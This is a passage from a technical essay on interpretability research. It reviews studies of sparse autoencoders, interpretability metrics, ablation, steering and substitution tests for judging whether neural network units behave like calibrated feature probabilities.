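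In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder contains the latents' directions. The table shows results for one common SAE design with 73,728 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. The last column is the accuracy of the best single latent at recognising properties such as a text's topic or sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5.

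| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best latent |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder was close to its random initialization. The researchers conclude that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

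This is convincing for the accuracy of the best latent, since some of 73,728 latents will match almost any property by chance. It is less convincing for the interpretability score. The SAE that scored 0.88 had a fully trained encoder, so training had determined when its latents were active. Its decoder could also still move toward real features, because a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point, the minimum this experiment allowed, and a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature's direction. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The random encoder is the better control for claims about activations, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

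### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare latents with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by generating artificial activations from features they chose themselves.

1. Give each of 16,384 features a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and adjust the directions to reduce their overlap.
2. For each sample, decide at random which features are present. Common features are present far more often than rare ones, and some tend to occur together. Most features belong to trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent, "dog", is too. Features with the same parent never occur together.
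3. Give each present feature a random strength $c_i$ and add up the directions $d_i$ in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector *b*:

$$a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, which contain 34 features each on average. They matched each latent to the feature whose direction was closest to the latent's decoder direction, and counted the latent as active whenever its activation was above zero. They then calculated each latent's precision, recall and F1 for its matched feature and averaged each score over all latents.

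The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers, trained with labels on the same activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to extract, even though the data exactly fitted the assumptions behind SAEs.

Reconstruction was a poor guide to the quality of the latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but their F1 fell, because the extra interference between features gave them more accidental overlaps to use. The Matryoshka design had the best F1 but reconstructed the data poorly.

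A close match in direction doesn't guarantee good detection either. When the features varied more in strength, the latents' directions matched the true ones better, but F1 fell for every design. F1 probably fell because weak instances of a feature are hard to distinguish from interference.

In other experiments with known answers, SAEs also reconstructed their inputs well but learned poor features. Korznikov and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 3,200 features of very unequal frequency. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The Sparse Transformer allows a test on real text, because we know the vector that each neuron adds to the output. An SAE trained on one block's output had a reconstruction error of 3.8%, but the average cosine between a neuron's vector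 and the closest latent was 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the block's output from its input, reached 0.709.

SynthSAEBench's average F1 ignores features that have no latent of their own, and with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, there are at least 12,288 of these. The benchmark also treats latents as on-off detectors, so it doesn't test calibration. In its data, a feature with a strength of 4 is just as certainly present as one with a strength of 5, so an accurate latent's activation would measure the feature's intensity rather than the probability that it is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum test and acknowledge that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

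### Splitting, absorption and the sparsity level

Two common faults of SAEs can make a latent look cleaner than it is. In feature splitting, several latents divide up a feature that a smaller SAE represents with one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a token in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. For the letter L, two latents together detected the letter much better than the best single latent, while for N a second latent added little. If one latent covered 60% of tokens starting with L and another covered the remaining 40%, both could have perfect precision, but neither's activation would be a good estimate of the probability that a token starts with L, because each would be inactive on many tokens that do.

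In feature absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose an SAE has one latent for dogs and another for golden retrievers. A photograph of a golden retriever should activate both. But if the golden retriever latent's direction also includes the "dog" direction, the SAE can reconstruct the photograph just as well with only that latent active. Since training rewards sparsity, the dog latent may stop activating on golden retrievers.

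Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, and 40 of those show golden retrievers. After absorption, the dog latent is active only on the other 160 dog photographs. Its precision is still 1 and it is sparser, but its recall has dropped to 0.8. About 5% of the photographs where it is inactive show a dog. Anyone who looked only at its strongest activations would still call it a perfect dog detector. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent had a similar gap. It was inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", where another latent fired.

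Both faults were more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was also more common in wider ones. So an SAE can score better on sparsity while its latents behave less like probabilities of the features people name.

An earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), tested how the chosen sparsity level affects the features an SAE learns. In its artificial data, an average of 11 features were present at a time. An SAE that also had 11 active latents on average learned the true features exactly. With only 5, the SAE mixed features that tended to occur together, and every latent was affected. With 18, it also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct, so too much sparsity did more damage than too little in this experiment.

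With real activations, nobody knows the right number of active latents, and it may differ by purpose. In SynthSAEBench, allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision, so the choice depends partly on which errors matter more. Researchers who compare two SAEs should at least report results at several sparsity levels.

### Improving the score but not the neuron

It is easy to improve a vertex or sparsity score without changing what a neuron detects. For example, we can pass neuron D's two values, 0.6 and 0.4, through a steep sigmoid centred on 0.5:

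$$a'=\sigma\big(50(a-0.5)\big)$$

This turns 0.6 into 0.993 and 0.4 into 0.007. For comparison, the table includes a neuron whose activation is unrelated to the feature. It outputs 0.6 on the 20 inputs where B is on and 0.4 on the rest.

| Measure | D before | D after | Unrelated neuron before | Unrelated neuron after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 4a(1−a) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Treves-Rolls ratio | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
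| AUC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resolution | 0.1225 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.168 | 0.040 | 0.224 | 0.316 |

Both neurons now look sparse and vertex-aligned. Neither has gained any information, because the rescaling is reversible. D's Brier score improves a lot, but only because D's higher value already marked inputs that usually contain the feature. The same rescaling makes the unrelated neuron's Brier score worse.

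Training can have the same effect. Suppose a researcher trains the network to keep the mean of 4*a*(1−*a*) low. If D is a sigmoid neuron, its weighted sums are 0.41 and −0.41. Multiplying its weights and bias by about 12 gives nearly the same values as the steep sigmoid. The next layer can cancel the change by dividing D's outgoing weight by about 5 and adjusting its own biases. The network then computes the same thing as before but has a much better vertex score.

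### Softmax linear units

A well-known attempt to train more interpretable neurons ran into a subtler version of this problem. In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP blocks of Anthropic's language models with one they called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x)$$

Each neuron's input is multiplied by its softmax value, so neurons with large inputs suppress the others. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). An input concentrated on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The researchers hoped this would make the network more likely to give features their own neurons instead of spreading them over many.

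SoLU alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU restored performance.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at text snippets that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model at five sizes. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

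The normalisation step complicates this result, because the evaluators looked at activations from before that step. For example, one feature might produce the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and another (1, 1, 0, 0). After SoLU, their largest activations are about 3.8 and 0.37, so the spread-out feature looks negligible. Normalisation then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1). These vectors have the same length, so the spread-out feature can affect later layers as much as the concentrated one.

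Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models did use this route. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After normalisation, many more of the neuron's weak activations were unrelated to those words. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the sorting was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which.

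They called SoLU a "double-edged sword" that makes some features easier to study but may hide others in small activations. They warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood all the features. They still considered it an improvement because they could understand many more neurons than before, particularly in the first layer.

Elhage and colleagues later added a more pessimistic note about the metric. A neuron's strongest activations show only whether it responds to one thing when it is strongly active. The researchers had hoped that this would also indicate how the neuron behaves in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least for models designed to do well on the strongest activations. They concluded that the metric was probably a poor guide for comparing architectures.

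The Sparse Transformer avoids part of the problem because TopK sets all but the largest activations to exactly zero, so a later step cannot enlarge them. The network could still represent a feature with a combination of the eight active neurons, which a test of single neurons would miss. The researchers also chose active examples in proportion to their activation strength, so the score gives more weight to strong activations. Testing the neurons separately at weak, medium and strong activations would show whether the high score holds at each level.

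### Controls to run alongside a score

- Random weights: replace the network's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, retrain any SAE, and repeat the scoring. Only the amount by which the real network beats this baseline is evidence of something learned.
- Shuffled labels: assign the labels to inputs at random and repeat the whole search for the best neuron. If 10,000 neurons each fired at random on 20 of our 100 inputs, the best one would usually hit 10 or 11 of the 20 inputs with the feature, giving an F1 of 0.50 or 0.55 by chance.
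- Rotated axes: score random mixtures of neurons as well as the neurons themselves. A mixture is rarely exactly zero, so give it a threshold that makes it active as often as the neurons are.
- Matched firing rates: when comparing two models, set thresholds so that their neurons are active on the same share of inputs. Report the scores without thresholds too, because weak activations also affect the network's output.
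- Held-out inputs: choose the feature, the threshold and any conversion to probabilities on one set of documents, and calculate the scores on another. Include weak activations and near misses, such as "Tom" without "Hello".

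## Testing whether the network uses the value as a probability

Suppose a network contains an exact copy of neuron A, and later layers take input from the copy but not from A. A's activation still matches how often a dog is present, so it passes every calibration test, but deleting A would not change the output. To find out how the rest of the network uses an activation, a researcher has to change it and see how the output changes.

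### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution. Zero ablation sets its activation to 0 on every input, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average. The choice matters even for the constant neuron C. Mean ablation leaves C unchanged, but zero ablation removes a constant that the next layer may depend on, which can raise the network's loss (its prediction error).

If mean ablation raises the loss, the network uses the neuron's variation, though not necessarily for the feature in the neuron's description. If the loss stays the same, the network may not use the neuron, or another neuron may carry the same information. For example, if two neurons are identical and a later unit responds when either is on, deleting one has no effect unless the other is deleted too.

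Steering sets an activation to a chosen value, or adds a multiple of a direction to a layer's activations. A researcher might set a dog neuron to 0.9 on a photograph of an empty street and check whether the model now describes a dog. If it does, the neuron can influence whether the model describes a dog. But a very large value may have effects that never occur in normal use. Raising the activation from 0 to 1 in small steps is a more informative test of whether the network uses the value as a probability. If the output jumps at one point and is flat elsewhere, this indicates that later layers apply a threshold.

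*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a threshold of this kind. The unit that represents how deeply a list is nested gets its value from an attention head, which averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A later head responds only if this average is high enough. The researchers inferred that a longer list should dilute the average, and the model indeed often failed to close long nested lists correctly. Since the nesting was no less certain in the long lists, the drop in value can't have represented a lower probability.

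### Strong and weak activations

Descriptions of neurons usually come from the inputs that activate them most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every image in a standard test set. They then added up the absolute sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most. Each neuron was a channel, which has one activation for each region of the image, so they ranked images by the channel's average activation.

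| Share of images, strongest first | Share of effect, all neurons | First layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

Strong activations have a larger effect per image, but most of the total effect comes from images with weaker activations. This is good evidence against judging a neuron by its top 15 images.

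The exact percentages depend on the ablation method. If a neuron's effect were proportional to the change in its activation, zero ablation would attribute 90% of neuron A's effect to its 20 strongest inputs, but 27% of neuron D's, because of D's constant 0.4. Mean ablation would give 50% for both, since deviations above and below a mean always balance. Adding absolute changes also counts tiny effects on thousands of images, even if they help on some images and hurt on others.

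Weaker activations can also mean something different from strong ones. One neuron in the last block responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The probability of a dog would therefore fall as this neuron's activation rose towards its maximum.

### A substitution test

Ablation shows whether a neuron matters, but not whether later layers treat its value as a probability. A researcher could test this by substituting other values:

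1. Choose held-out inputs with labels, and record the neuron's activations and the network's loss.
2. Replace every activation with itself, to check that the code reproduces the original output. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, ran this check before changing neurons in CLIP and allowed a difference of at most one millionth.
3. Replace every activation with the neuron's mean. If the loss doesn't change, the network doesn't need the neuron's variation on these inputs, and the remaining steps can't show much.
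4. Replace activations above a threshold with one high value and the rest with one low value, such as 1 and 0.
5. Replace every activation with its recalibrated probability, stretched to the neuron's usual range.
6. Replace every activation with one from another random input in the same narrow activation range.
7. Compare the changes in loss.

The test needs a neuron with at least three levels, because steps 4 and 5 can restore exactly the original values of neurons A and D, which have only two. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on 60 photographs, 2 on 20 and 10 on the last 20. A dog appears in none of the first group, half of the second and all of the third. The recalibrated probabilities are therefore 0, 0.5 and 1, which become 0, 5 and 10 on the neuron's scale. The on-off replacement turns both 2 and 10 into 10. The network outputs a probability of "dog", and its loss is the Brier score. The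 table shows four ways later layers might turn the activation into this output.

| Later layers | Original loss | Mean | On or off | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the activation by 10 | 0.068 | 0.214 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Divide it by 4, with a maximum of 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Output 1 if it is above 1, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ignore it and always output 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

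In the third row, the on-off replacement does no harm, although mean ablation is very harmful. The later layers depend only on whether the neuron is on, so the difference between activations of 2 and 10 doesn't affect the output, even though an observer can learn something from it.

In the first row, the later layers use the activation proportionally, as if it were a probability on a scale of 0 to 10. The recalibrated values lower the loss because the original 2 was too low. Training would usually have made such an easy improvement already. If the activation were already proportional to the probability, recalibration would leave the loss unchanged and the on-off replacement would raise it. Those two results together would be the best evidence that the network uses the value as a probability.

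In the second row, the network outputs the correct probability at every level, but recalibration doubles its loss because the later layers already convert the activation to a probability, so the replacement value is converted twice. A rise in loss at step 5 therefore doesn't refute the probability reading. To check for such a conversion, the researcher can set the activation to different values and compare the output with the observed frequencies. Here an activation of 2 gives an output of 0.5, which matches the observed frequency.

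The loss can also rise because the activation carries something besides the probability that later layers use, such as the size of the dog, and the replacement erases it. Step 6 detects information carried by small differences in activation. In the earlier snow example, swapping neuron A's values of 0.91 and 0.89 among photographs would destroy the information about snow. If the loss rose, later layers must have been using it. The range has to be narrow because swaps across a wide range would also change the probability.

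All these replacements leave the other neurons unchanged, so they can create combinations of activations that no real input produces. One neuron's effect in a large network may also be tiny, so the researcher may need many inputs to measure it.

### Published substitutions

The full test is an illustration, but published experiments cover parts of it. Oikarinen and Weng's "ablation scoring" comes closest to step 5. They replaced a neuron's activation with a weighted sum of concept probabilities, such as a multiple of the probability of "dog" plus a multiple of the probability of "pet", and fitted the scale to the neuron. A separate image-and-text model estimated the probabilities. With *L* for the loss on an image, the score is

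$$1-\frac{\sum|L_{\text{replaced}}-L_{\text{original}}|}{\sum|L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{original}}|}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect replacement of the neuron's activations and 0 for replacing them with their mean. In the last block of ResNet-50, descriptions from three earlier methods averaged about 0.02 or less, and Oikarinen and Weng's best method averaged 0.073. The concept probabilities therefore did little better than a constant, although their correlation with the activations averaged 0.38.

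The low scores could come from poor descriptions, errors in the estimated probabilities or neurons that have no simple meaning. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that the neurons are a large part of the problem. Their results are good evidence that the available concepts could not replace these neurons. But their probabilities came from another model rather than from the neurons' activations, so the results don't rule out that later layers use a neuron's activation as the probability of a feature nobody has named.

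Studies of binary and quantised activations use methods closer to the on-off replacement. *SPARLING* (2023) concerns networks with an extremely sparse intermediate layer. The researchers sorted the layer's non-zero activations into bins of equal size, looked for the smallest number of bins that changed accuracy by no more than about 0.1%, and settled on 16. The exact values mattered less when fewer units were active, which suggests that very sparse units may behave more like on-off switches.

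Other researchers trained networks with binary units from the start. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026), a layer expands the input into many units and keeps only the most active ones. Making these units binary didn't reduce accuracy on classification tasks, while dense layers lost about 0.4 percentage points. But these networks were trained with binary values, so the result doesn't show that a network trained with graded values doesn't use the grading.

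The results for autoencoders are mixed. When Quirke and colleagues replaced a language model's activations with the output of their binary latents, the model's loss rose more than with continuous latents. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction error between its binary design and the baselines. Quirke and colleagues' measure is more relevant here because the language model's loss depends on the parts of the activations that later layers use, whereas reconstruction error weights all parts equally.

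### Scores from observation and effects of interventions

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from observing activations without changing them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do. In its simplest example, two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect. More generally, two networks could respond identically to every combination of activations that natural inputs produce and still respond differently when a researcher pushes the activations in a new direction.

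However, the researcher can calculate the network's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues multiply this sensitivity by the change an intervention makes to the activation, average over prompts, and call the result the attribution. They compared it with predictions from a linear regression of the output on a latent's activation. The comparison used SAEs for four language models and tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers.

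For latents selected by an existing importance test, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% as large as the regression coefficient. Attribution matched the effects of small steering steps almost exactly. When ablating a latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression.

The second comparison makes the regression look worse than guessing because a prediction of no effect counts as wrong. In three of the four models, the regression predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected latents that had an attribution. Nearly all of these latents were never active at the last token, the only one the regression used. Including other tokens mostly fixed this, but the regression still overstated the effects, so the main finding is well supported. The gradient's predictions were also far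 off for most latents when Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's maximum activation.

Interpretability scores also only weakly predict how well steering works. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

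The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and close to zero or slightly negative among those with more than 500 active latents per token, although each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This more than doubled the average steering score for each model. Interpretability correlated at about −0.07 with the improvement, which they take as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful for the most effective latents. That conclusion is too strong, because they measured the improvement as a percentage of the SAE's original score. SAEs with low original scores had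 more room to improve, so interpretability could be unrelated to the improvement and still be related to the final score.

Quirke and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship when they ablated latents. They grouped latents by interpretability score, kept the total number of activations in each group about equal, and removed one group at a time. Almost all groups had the same effect on the language model's loss, but two groups with very high scores had a larger effect. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the two kinds of quality moved in opposite directions as more latents were allowed to be active. Latents became harder to explain by patterns in the text, but ablating one affected fewer of the possible next tokens. This held until the number of active latents approached the number of dimensions in the layer.

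### Features of the activations or of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that choosing a different score would not solve the problem. Researchers who study a layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features that explain patterns in the activations, rather than features that the model uses in its computations. The post applies this argument to both SAEs and the study of individual neurons.

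Activations can contain patterns from the data that the model never uses. For example, if every input (*x*, *y*) lies on a complicated curve, the activations will trace that curve even in a model that treats *x* and *y* as unrelated. An SAE may also divide a curve into 500 segments when the model's later layers use a different set of 100. It may learn latents for "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because only one of them is active at a time, even though later layers use colour and shape separately.

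The last example is the most relevant to single neurons. Suppose a network approximates *x*² with a weighted sum of ten ReLU neurons, and one might switch on whenever *x* is above 3. If we record its output as 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, it would be a perfectly calibrated detector of "*x* is above 3". But later layers receive only the weighted sum, so "*x* is above 3" may be a by-product of how the network approximates the curve.

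In the discussion of the post, one reader replied that researchers can change a proposed feature and check whether the output changes as expected. The post's defenders answered that this gives some evidence of a causal role, but doesn't distinguish the model's own feature from a merely similar direction. Others objected that concepts people can understand are useful even if the model divides them up differently. For example, if a latent for "red square" is active, we know that the layer represents red and square. The defenders replied that raw neurons also contain all the information, and that the whole task is to find how the model divides it up. Several readers thought the examples were plausible but the title was too strong, and the defenders agreed that the argument was not conclusive.

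For testing one neuron, the argument supports adding interventions while still measuring activations. Calibration against "*x* is above 3" would still correctly describe the input, but it would be a mistake to assume that the network treats "*x* is above 3" as a separate fact.

### Describing a unit by its inputs or by its effects

Researchers should describe both what activates a unit and what the unit does, because the two can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is most active on text about bidding and competition in business, and that makes the word "war" more likely when active. The unit seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "bidding war", which researchers could miss if they described only its inputs or only its effect.

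They compared three ways to describe a unit. In each, a language model wrote the description, based on one of the following:

- the texts that activate the unit most
- the tokens that the unit's output direction promotes or suppresses most, calculated much as in ROTATE
- the tokens whose scores change most when the researcher amplifies the unit

The researchers tested the descriptions on thousands of SAE latents and MLP neurons. The input test was similar to the faithfulness test for ROTATE. A description passed if five sentences written to match it activated the unit more on average than five neutral ones. For the output test, they steered the model with the unit and with two random units. A judge then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

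Descriptions based on inputs usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on effects did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence did better on both tests than using any one kind, except that one elaborate input-based method remained the best on the input test.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of description contain different information, but weaker evidence about graded values. The input test requires only a higher average activation, and the output test holds the unit at strongly positive or negative values throughout the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore didn't test whether an activation half as large has half the effect.

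Calibration is measured against labels of inputs, so it is natural to define the feature from the input description. The "war" unit could be a well-calibrated detector of competitive business contexts, while later layers use its value as one input when predicting "war". A substitution test for this unit should use probabilities from labels for the business context and measure the change in loss mainly at positions where "war" is a plausible next word.
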